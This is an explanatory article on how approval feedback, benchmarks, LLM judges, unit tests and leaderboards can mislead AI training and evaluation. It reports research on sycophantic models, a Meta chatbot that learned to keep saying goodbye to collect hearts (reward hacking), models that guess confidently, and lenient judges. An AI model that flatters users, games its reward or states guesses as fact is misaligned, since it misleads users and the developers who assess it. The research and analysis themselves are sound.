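In the live conversations, sycophantic conversations scored 0.46 points higher on quality than critical ones, on a seven-point scale. The published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen sycophantic conversation would outscore a randomly chosen critical one about 59% of the time. That is more than the 55% in the table above, so a preference of this size could produce considerable drift even if no feedback were missing.

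But Cheng and colleagues compared sycophancy with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. For the live conversations, they also asked participants for ambiguous conflicts, so some people who were told they were in the wrong may have been in the right and had good reason to give a low rating. The results show that people prefer support to criticism of their own conduct, but are weaker evidence that they prefer a flattering answer to a balanced one.

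Knowing about flattery may not be enough to resist it. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that users are aware models flatter them. In one experiment, participants who believed a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed a person had written it, but the reply influenced both groups' judgment of the conflict equally.

People judging answers to somebody else's question seem less fond of flattery. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, wrote 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical technique. For each one they produced two answers that differed mainly in how much they flattered the user. Three raters compared each pair, and the majority chose the flattering answer only about half the time. (Language models acting as judges chose it 75–85% of the time.)

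The contrast with the conflict experiments fits the conjecture that people who write the request are more biased raters. It isn't a clean test, because the materials also differed. The paired answers gave effusive praise for asking an insightful question, which is easier to find irritating than reassurance about a quarrel.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for features that reward models might learn to favour. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set, people chose an answer with a list over one without 65.5% of the time, and an answer with technical jargon over one without 54.4% of the time. Answers with lists may often be better, but if none of the preference for them reflected quality, it would multiply the odds of a list by about 25 at β = 0.2.

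They then retrained the reward models on extra examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature lost. Across all features, the models went from disagreeing with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs to 32.5%. But for sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models had already been choosing flattering answers slightly less often than people did.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because agreement is correlated with perceived quality in the comparisons themselves. The argument is theoretical, with no experiment to support it, and the even split among independent raters counts against its strongest form. Choosing different raters may change the preference for agreement, even if collecting more ratings from the same people does not.

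### Sycophancy before approval training

Models can also be sycophantic before anyone trains them on approval. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 saved versions of open models with seven or eight billion parameters each. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, while others had gone through later stages, such as imitating good answers and learning from preference data.

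Researchers usually measure sycophancy by how often a model changes its answer. This can mislead, because the answer changes only if the user's claim shifts the model by more than its initial preference for that answer. A base model that favours the right answer by 2 units of log-odds will change its answer if a user's wrong claim shifts it by 2.5. If the finished model favours the right answer by 4 units and the claim shifts it by 3, it will keep its answer even though the claim influenced it more. Yao and colleagues therefore measured the initial preference and the shift separately on multiple-choice questions.

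They found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. The first was already present in every base model: the model shifted towards a wrong answer when the prompt attributed it to somebody, and shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable source. The second was dropping an answer when the user objected. Base models largely kept their answers if the objection gave no reason, while every version with later training dropped them more often. If the user also named an alternative, most of the versions with later training gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

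Training on approval therefore cannot explain all sycophancy. It may explain some of the caving in conversation, but those later stages included imitation as well as preference training. Other work, cited by Yao and colleagues, is divided. Blank and colleagues (2026) found that caving grows mainly during preference training, while Genadi and colleagues (2026) found that some smaller base models already give up their answers about half the time. In the drift formula, the starting share p is the base model's existing sycophancy, which training can then increase or reduce.

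### Training on "Love" reactions

The closest published case to training on praise alone comes from Meta. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Love Reactions, which are hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message by holding a finger on it. Only about one message in a thousand receives one.

Han and colleagues first checked which kinds of feedback were associated with users coming back. A ten-percentage-point rise in the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. The same rise in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. Thumbs-down data were thus available and informative, but the researchers chose hearts as their main signal.

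They then trained a reward model on one million messages to predict whether a message would get a heart. Messages with a heart were labeled 1 and all others 0, as they would be if the only feedback were a like button. To give the model enough positive examples, they raised the share of messages with hearts to 10%. The model predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests. But it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

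In reinforcement learning, Han and colleagues combined this model with two others, for helpfulness and safety, trained on experts' comparisons. The overall reward therefore included some negative judgments. They trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
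|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The version with the highest weight learned to say goodbye more often. Users often attach a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. This version sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and in one example it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The odds of a "bye" rose fourfold, the same increase that two rounds of pure filtering would produce if such messages were twice as likely as others to pass the filter.

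Both versions trained on hearts also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Approval rose while another measure of quality fell, as with the flattering version described earlier. But the helpfulness score is a prediction of what experts would prefer, so the 16% drop doesn't directly measure harm to users.

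The study did not include a version trained on both hearts and thumbs down, so it can't show how much of the problem came from leaving out negative feedback. Training on thumbs down as well would probably have reduced the repeated goodbyes, which are hard to like. It might have had less effect on the cheerful tone, which many users seem to have enjoyed.

### What negative examples add

Abdolmaleki and colleagues compared training on accepted answers alone (the filtering described at the start), on rejected answers alone, and on both. Their method for rejected answers uses the fact that if every answer is either accepted or rejected, removing the rejected ones from the model's output leaves the accepted ones. In theory, training on rejected answers alone can therefore produce the same model as training on accepted answers alone.

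In practice, training on rejected answers alone needs a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It lowers the probability of those answers but, unlike training on accepted answers, gives the model nothing to imitate. The probability can keep falling without limit, which can ruin good answers as well. In simulated control tasks, training on rejections alone worked only with a fairly strong penalty, while training on acceptances worked with or without one.

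The identity also fails when most answers have no label. In the original button example, 10,000 answers received 120 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down. A model trained only on the thumbs up would imitate those 120 answers and ignore the rest, so it would drift towards whatever made users press the button. A model trained only on the thumbs down would move away from those 20 answers but otherwise stay close to the full 10,000, leaving most of its behaviour unchanged.

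An experiment on stacking objects with a robot arm shows how valuable failures can be in training. Many of the recorded attempts were bad, and a program that imitated all of them earned an average reward of 24. Imitating only the successful steps from a smaller labelled set gave 27. Imitating everything while moving away from the labelled failures gave 77, and adding the labelled successes raised that to 93. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they built the dataset to make this effect strong.

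They also trained a small language model, Gemma 2B, on acceptances and rejections taken from a reward model's scores. The model learned fastest when it was trained on both kinds of feedback, but it also exploited flaws in the reward model soonest, and partway through training its answers got worse according to a separate judge, GPT-4. The reward model had labelled half of the answers as bad, but its errors affected the "bad" labels as much as the "good" ones.

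Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, avoided that problem by using mathematics questions, whose answers a program can check. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its correct attempts alone, on its wrong attempts alone, or on both. On sets of competition problems including MATH and AIME 2025, they measured the share of problems it solved in one attempt and the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

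| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Rewarding correct attempts | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Penalising wrong attempts | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both, with rewards at one tenth weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Penalties alone improved single attempts about as much as rewards alone. But rewards reduced the number of MATH problems that the model could solve at all, and penalties did not. (The AIME set has only 30 problems, so ten percentage points there is a difference of three problems.)

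Rewarding one correct solution raises its probability at the expense of all others, including other correct ones, so the model settles on the solutions it happened to find early. Penalising a wrong solution spreads its probability over the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already were, and these updates stop once the model no longer makes the mistake. If praise has the same effect on a chat assistant as rewarding correct solutions, users will see fewer kinds of answer, and later feedback can't favour a kind that no longer appears.

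These results may not carry over to approval data, because users can also give a thumbs down to a true but unwelcome answer. Suppose users sincerely approve 55% of agreeable answers and 50% of plain ones, and reject the rest. Keeping only the approved answers multiplies the odds of agreeableness by 1.1 per round. Also dividing each answer's probability by its chance of rejection would multiply the odds by a further 50/45, for a total factor of 1.22. After ten rounds, the agreeable share would rise from 50% to 88%, compared with 72% using approvals alone.

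## Tests and judges that let wrong answers go free

Penalising wrong attempts improved the mathematics model about as much as rewarding correct ones, but most benchmarks don't penalise wrong answers. They award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an *abstention* (an answer such as "I don't know"). Some wrong answers earn the point because the program or model that marks the test fails to detect the error.

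### Why guessing pays

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. Model A abstains on the other 40, while model B guesses and gets 4 right and 36 wrong. With no penalty for wrong answers, B scores 64 and A scores 60, so B ranks higher even though it knows no more than A and A makes no errors. If the test deducted one point for each wrong answer, A would still score 60 and B would score 28.

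If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns none, a model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p when it answers and zero when it abstains, so guessing can never lower its expected score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models still *hallucinate*, or state plausible falsehoods with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A model that guesses 365 unfamiliar birthdays will get about one right, so it will score about one point higher than a model that abstains on all of them.

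Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that a model that cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones will produce invalid ones. Its error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements in a set that is half valid and half invalid. Birthdays are a hard case because they follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

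Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the way benchmarks are scored discourages this. Kalai and colleagues examined how ten popular benchmarks grade answers. Nine, including MMLU-Pro, the programming benchmark SWE-bench and the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions may lead the rater to score an honest "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that extra tests for hallucination will help much while the best-known benchmarks still reward guessing.

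The proof that guessing raises the expected score is trivial, as the paper acknowledges, and it does not show how much hallucination the scoring causes. Measuring that would require developing the same model under both scoring rules, and the paper reports no such experiment. The size of the upward bias also depends on how much an error harms the user. Accuracy is a fair measure for someone who can check each answer in a second, but it is much too favourable for someone who will act on the answer without checking it.

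### Penalties and confidence thresholds

If a wrong answer costs w points, a model that is right with probability p expects p − w(1 − p) points from answering. This is positive only when p/(1 − p) is greater than w. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty should therefore be

w = t/(1 − t).

Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% require penalties of 1, 3 and 9, respectively. (The paper lists 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Ordinary scoring has a threshold of zero.

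The size of the penalty can decide which model wins. Imagine a test of 100 questions and a model that is 95% sure of its answer to 50 of them, 70% sure on 30 and 30% sure on 20. If those confidences are accurate, its expected score depends on when it chooses to answer:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answers everything | Answers if over 50% sure | Answers if over 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.5 | 68.5 | 47.5 |
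| 1 | 49 | 57 | 45 |
| 3 | −2 | 34 | 40 |
| 9 | −155 | −35 | 25 |

All three columns describe a model with the same knowledge. If the test does not state the penalty, the model has to guess which strategy the examiner wants, and the ranking will partly reflect that guess. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that established benchmarks such as SWE-bench state the threshold in the instructions for each question. A model would not have to report a probability. An examiner could check whether it follows the instruction by raising the threshold and seeing whether its errors become rarer.

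### Negative marking in examinations

Some exams for people have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues list the Indian entrance exams JEE, NEET and GATE, the competitions of the Mathematical Association of America, and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE tests.

The usual penalty on a multiple-choice test is just large enough to make blind guessing worthless. With k options, a blind guess is right with probability 1/k, and putting t = 1/k into the formula gives a penalty of 1/(k − 1). The SAT, a US college admissions test, had five options per question and took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer. A student who guessed blindly on every question would score zero on average, compared with 20% of the marks without the penalty.

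The main objection is that this rule penalises cautious test-takers. A student who can rule out two of the five options has a one-in-three chance of being right and expects to gain a sixth of a point by guessing. If two students can each do this on twelve questions, and one guesses while the other leaves them blank, the one who guesses will score two points higher on average. That difference reflects their willingness to take a risk or how well they understood the rule, neither of which the test is meant to measure.

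The College Board dropped the SAT's penalty for wrong answers when it redesigned the test in 2016. It presented the change as a simplification that would encourage students to give their best answer to every question. The new rule makes scores noisier because they include lucky guesses, but the best strategy is now the same for everyone and requires no judgment about risk.

This objection is much weaker for AI models. An admissions test is meant to measure knowledge, and a student's caution distorts that measurement. A chat assistant's answers don't show which ones are guesses, so users also need to know how readily it guesses. Developers can also train a model to abstain more or less often, whereas a timid student has to take the exam as they are.

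### What penalties do to AI rankings

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a penalised benchmark on behalf of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The instructions told models to answer only if they were confident, and that abstaining was better than being wrong. Out of 100 possible points, the score is

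100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

Partly correct answers and abstentions count as zero. The penalty of 1 for a wrong answer corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, although an instruction to be "confident" is vaguer than the explicit threshold Kalai and colleagues want. The benchmark also reports a *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right.

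At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about half of all questions incorrectly and had a net score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a score of 4.8, although its accuracy was 36%. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and placed fourth.

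Scores have risen a lot since then. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released a revised version without the questions that had become too easy. The table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Net score (penalty 1) | Score if the penalty were 3 |
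|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | 46 | about 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 48 | about 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 54 | about 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 46 | about 42 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly but trails both Opus 5.5 and Carbon on net score, and Argon draws level with it despite having accuracy twenty points lower. The last column exaggerates the effect of a higher penalty, because models might guess less if their instructions included the three-point penalty for errors. Even so, a user for whom errors are a serious problem would choose a different model than a user who looks only at accuracy.

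Accuracy can also hide an improvement. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Argon's accuracy on the older version of the benchmark was 50%, five points below its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 13 points below GPT-6 Astra. But Argon guessed so much less than Astra that their net scores were almost equal, at 42 and 43.

The hallucination rate is not a good target by itself, since the easiest way to lower it is to abstain. On an earlier results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that was nowhere near the top for accuracy or net score. The net score avoids this problem now that good models score far above zero, which is what a model would get by always abstaining.

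AA-Omniscience, which penalizes wrong answers, is one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's main ranking of models, although Kalai and colleagues worried that tests with penalties would remain marginal. Another Artificial Analysis index uses the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline.

### Judges that rarely reject

Penalties only work if the grader recognises wrong answers. For AA-Omniscience, a language model compares each answer with a known correct one, which is fairly easy when the answer is a date or a name. Many tasks have no single right answer, so developers use a language model to judge whether each response is acceptable.

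Let p be the share of answers that really are acceptable. Let s be the *true positive rate*, the share of acceptable answers that the judge passes, and q the *true negative rate*, the share of unacceptable answers that it rejects. The judge passes a fraction s of the good answers and 1 − q of the bad ones, so

measured pass rate = s·p + (1 − q)(1 − p).

With s = 0.96 and q = 0.25, the results are:

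| True pass rate | Measured pass rate | Upward bias in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% | 75.0 |
| 20% | 79.2% | 59.2 |
| 50% | 85.5% | 35.5 |
| 80% | 91.8% | 11.8 |
| 95% | 95.0% | 0 |
| 100% | 96.0% | −4.0 |

A model that is always wrong would pass three quarters of the time. The judge also compresses differences between models. Each extra point of true pass rate raises the measured rate by only s + q − 1 = 0.21 points, so a 30-point gap between two models shrinks to about six. Above a true pass rate of about 95%, the judge rejects more good answers than it passes bad ones, and the bias becomes negative.

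These values of s and q come from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which measured how well 14 language models could judge feedback on programming. Each model wrote feedback to help high-school students fix mistakes in 366 faulty Python programs, then judged the feedback from all 14 models. Human experts spent about 200 hours labelling the feedback from additional models, which brought the number of models with human labels to six.

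Most judges accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. It resembles sycophancy, except that the judge is approving another model's work and has no user's opinion to agree with.

High overall accuracy had hidden the problem, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid and a judge that passed everything would have been right 92.5% of the time. The small share of invalid feedback also kept the bias in the pass rate modest. With s = 0.96 and q = 0.25, a model whose feedback is 92.5% valid gets a measured rate of 94.4%. The compression is a bigger problem for anyone choosing between models, because this judge would shrink the gap between the best and worst of the six (95.4% and 86.5% valid) from nine points to two.

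Individual judges could also be too harsh. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of invalid feedback, the highest rate of any judge, but accepted only 83.8% of valid feedback. By the formula, it would give a score of 81% to a model whose feedback is 92.5% valid. The largest error by any single judge was also an underestimate, of 17.6 points, which put Qwen Coder Plus at 75.2% when the true figure was 92.8%. So even among judges with an agreeableness bias, a particular score may be too low.

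The study covers one task, and its newest judges date from 2025. Later models may well be better at finding errors, and rejection rates could differ for other kinds of work.

### Why more judges may not help

A majority vote among lenient judges can catch fewer bad answers than a single judge would. If three independent judges each reject 25% of bad answers, a majority will reject only 16% of them. Letting any one judge veto an answer would catch 58% of the bad ones, but the panel would then accept only 88% of the good ones.

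Real judges aren't independent, which limits both methods. If 14 independent judges each caught a quarter of the errors, all of them would miss the same error only 2% of the time. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, every judge missed more than a quarter of the invalid feedback. A majority vote rejected 19.2% of invalid feedback. Letting any four of the 14 judges veto an item raised this to 30.9%, while the panel still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback. But the researchers needed the human labels to find that four was the best number.

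Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three leading models judge the work of 32 others on 100 tasks. The judges ranked the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), but agreed less on scores for individual answers (0.72). Sharing only the structure of a scoring guide was enough to recover 62% of the total agreement. Song and colleagues conclude that judges often base their scores on the same surface features, even when they write elaborate critiques. The experiment measured agreement rather than leniency, but it helps explain how 14 models could all overlook the same error.

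Artificial Analysis has replaced the single judge in its version of a legal benchmark with a panel of three, according to its current results page. It also now gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if the document meets every criterion.

### Correcting for a lenient judge

When s and q are known, anyone can invert the formula to recover the true pass rate:

p = (measured pass rate + q − 1) / (s + q − 1).

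For a measured rate of 85.5%, this gives (0.855 − 0.75)/0.21, or 50%. The correction removes the bias but magnifies the noise almost fivefold, because it divides by 0.21. With 1,000 answers, the standard error is 1.1 points for the measured rate and 5.3 points for the corrected rate. People could get the same precision by checking about 90 answers, if they made no mistakes.

The result is also sensitive to q, the share of bad answers the judge rejects. If q is really 30%, a model that is right half the time will pass 83% of the time. Someone who believes q is 25% will correct this to 38% and underrate the model by 12 points.

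The judge's scores alone don't determine s and q. A measured rate of 85.5% could come from a mediocre model and a lenient judge, or from a good model and a perfect judge. Jain and colleagues extended the formula to estimate the quality of all 14 models and both rates for all 14 judges at once. They fitted these 42 unknowns to the judges' 196 pass rates for the models. Without human labels, the largest error on the six models was 15.8 points. Labels for one model reduced it to about the level of the best veto rule, 2.8 points, and labels for five models reduced it to 1.2.

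This method assumes that a judge is equally good at catching every model's errors, which could be false when a new model makes subtler mistakes. Suppose a judge rejects 25% of an old model's errors but only 15% of a new model's, and both models are right half the time. The new model's measured rate will be 90.5%, and the standard correction will turn that into 74%. A developer would see a 24-point improvement when the errors had only become more convincing. Somebody therefore has to label some of each new model's answers.

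### Unit tests accept faulty code and reject correct code

Programming benchmarks seem to avoid these difficulties because they run the code. SWE-bench gives a model a bug report from an open-source project and asks for a patch (a change to the code). The patch must pass a set of *unit tests*, small programs that check whether particular functions behave as they should. The model does not see the tests, most of which the project's developers wrote for their own fix. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of these problems that experts screened for unfair tests.

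Unit tests, like other judges, have a true positive rate and a true negative rate. They check only what their writer thought of, so a patch can pass them and still fix only part of the bug, break something else, or be too messy for the project to use.

Maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, are stricter than the tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches, about 90% of which had passed the tests. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers were not fully consistent, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human patches that the projects had already merged. Even after an adjustment for this, they would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. With the same adjustment, the models' benchmark scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than the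 rate at which maintainers would accept their patches.

Probably fewer than half of the passing patches were actually faulty, since the maintainers rejected some for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after criticism, and the newest models compared were from 2025. Even so, a company that treats the benchmark score as the share of bugs a model can fix without help will expect too much.

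Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests demanded details that a correct patch did not need. One test for the code checker Pylint tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the bug report never mentioned. A correct patch that used any other name would fail.
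- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the problem did not ask for. One problem for the mathematics library SymPy described a single bug, but the tests came from a fix for three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which a model had often failed and where unfair tests are likely to be concentrated. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If those problems were impossible, a model could score at most 84% without cheating. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

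However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, probably because it had seen some of the original fixes during training. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of a fix or a problem description from memory. Such memorization raises scores most on the unfair problems, where remembering the original fix is almost the only way to pass. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

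OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public problems are broken. Most of the faults penalise correct work, as before, but some tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's problems, and a review with AI agents put it at 4.1%. The top score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the problems are broken, the sound ones can account for at most 70 of those 80 points, so the best model must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests could explain some of those passes, as could lucky guesses about unstated requirements or memory of the original code.

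Whether unit tests overstate or understate a model's score depends on how good the model is. In the formula for judges, the two kinds of error cancel when (1 − q)(1 − p) equals (1 − s)p. For example, if tests accept 90% of correct patches and reject 70% of faulty ones, a model that solves 20% of problems will score 42%, and one that solves 50% will score 60%. A model that solves 75% will get an accurate score, but one that solves 90% will score only 84%. The same tests can therefore overstate the scores of an early generation of models and understate those of a later one, which makes progress look slower than it is.

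The published audits do not establish whether test errors raise or lower today's models' scores overall, because each audit looked mainly at one kind of error. The maintainers reviewed mostly patches that had passed, so they could find faulty work that the tests had accepted but little correct work that the tests had rejected. They also reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from problems that a model kept failing, so it was bound to find mostly cases where the tests had rejected correct work. An unbiased estimate would require experts to review a random sample of all patches, both passed and failed.

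Newer benchmarks are meant to be closer to the maintainers' standard. FrontierCode grades a model on whether a maintainer would merge its change. The highest score on version 1.1 that Artificial Analysis reported in October 2026 was 56%, by Claude Opus 5.5.

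## Leaderboards from which weak results can be withdrawn

Scores can mislead even when the grader is perfect if developers decide which results to publish. When a company tests many versions of a model and reports only the highest score, that score partly reflects luck. This practice is called best-of-N submission, and the best-known example comes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a site where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models.

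### How Arena turns votes into scores

Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes and converts each model's strength into a score:

score = 1,000 + 173.7 × strength.

The factor is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Ignoring ties, a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of votes against its rival, and one with a 10-point lead should win 51.4%.

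Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes. If a model's opponents are about as strong as it is, n votes give a standard error of 347/√n points. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, 6.3 after 3,000 and 3.5 after 10,000. Arena publishes a confidence interval with each score and takes the intervals into account when it ranks models. But an ordinary confidence interval is calculated as if the developer had tested the model only once, so it doesn't account for other versions that scored lower and never appeared on the leaderboard.

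### Private tests before release

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names, see the scores privately, and then choose which model to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined this practice using records of 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete on Arena. Singh, Nan and colleagues say in slides for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, that they learned of private testing from submitting models.

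Arena removes private tests from the data it releases, so the researchers collected 5,864 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025. They asked each anonymous model who had made it. By this count, Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, its family of open-weight models. Google had ten, the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images.

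These counts are approximate because models can misidentify their developer. For example, several of Arena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT. The researchers also saw no private scores except their own models', so the counts don't show how much any company gained.

The conference abstract does not name Meta but reports that one provider tested 27 variants before making public a model that ranked second. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that the Llama 4 model that had ranked so high was also not the one Meta released. The score therefore did not describe the model people downloaded.

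### Two trials with Cohere's models

To test how much a second submission helps, the researchers ran two trials in March 2025. In the first, they submitted two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were identical. In the second, they compared two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that had both done well in internal tests. The figures in brackets are the two sides of each confidence interval.

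| Trial | Lower score | Higher score | Models ranked in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1052 (±21/22) | 1069 (±19/23) | 4 |
| Different versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1059 (±18/23) | 1097 (±29/25) | 9 |

The 17-point gap between the identical copies can only be luck, and it isn't unusually large. If these are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two copies of the same model should differ by about 12 points on average. A developer who published only the higher of two such scores would overstate the model by 6 points on average.

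The 38-point gap in the second trial is harder to explain by luck. The two intervals overlap, but the standard error of the difference is about 17 points, so the gap is a little more than two standard errors. The higher-scoring version was probably better at winning votes, but how much better is uncertain.

### The simulation and Arena's reply

The researchers also simulated what a developer could gain from testing more variants. They assumed a family of models with an average score of 1200, generated votes, and recorded the highest score. The revised version of the paper gives two different results, a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary box and about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text and an appendix.

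The 100-point gain from 10 variants and the 50-point gain from 20 can't come from the same simulation, because testing more variants never lowers the expected maximum. By the formula for the best of N draws, the first requires scores with a standard deviation of 65 points, and the second only 27. Neither figure appears in the conference abstract or the text of the slides. The 50-point figure is better supported, since the appendix describes how the researchers obtained it.

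Arena rejected the 100-point claim in a published reply, objecting that the researchers had drawn scores from a bell curve whose arbitrarily chosen width determined the answer. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation did not use the Bradley–Terry model. The revised paper describes simulated votes scored with that model, which answers this part of the objection, but the researchers still had to assume how much the variants differ. Arena's own simulation, which used identical variants and started from real Arena data, showed a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Arena argued that even this gain disappears as new users vote.

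Arena also made several other points in the reply:

- The intervals for the two identical copies overlap, so their scores do not differ by more than ordinary noise.
- Any provider may test as many variants as the site has room for. Counting image models, Arena had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.
- Its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.
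- A good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and any sizeable gain in score has to come from a better model.

On the third point, Willison (2024) did quote the policy publicly a year before the dispute. The quoted passage allows anonymous tests of unreleased models, but it doesn't mention testing many variants and publishing only one. Arena promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that providers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier wording was not fully clear.

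### Luck and real differences between variants

If all of a developer's variants are equally good, the bias in the best score is the standard error multiplied by the constant given earlier for the best of N draws (2.25 for fifty, for example).

| Votes per variant | Standard error | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 6 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
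| 10,000 | 3.5 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

For 50 equal variants with 3,000 votes each, the result is 14 points. Arena's estimate was 11, and an appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 17.7, using an approximation that overestimates when there are few variants. The two sides roughly agree on how much luck can raise a score. A bias of 14 points corresponds to winning 52% of votes instead of 50%. Four models fitted into the 17-point gap between the identical Aya copies, so a bias of that size can raise a model several places where scores are close, though it would matter little if models were far apart.

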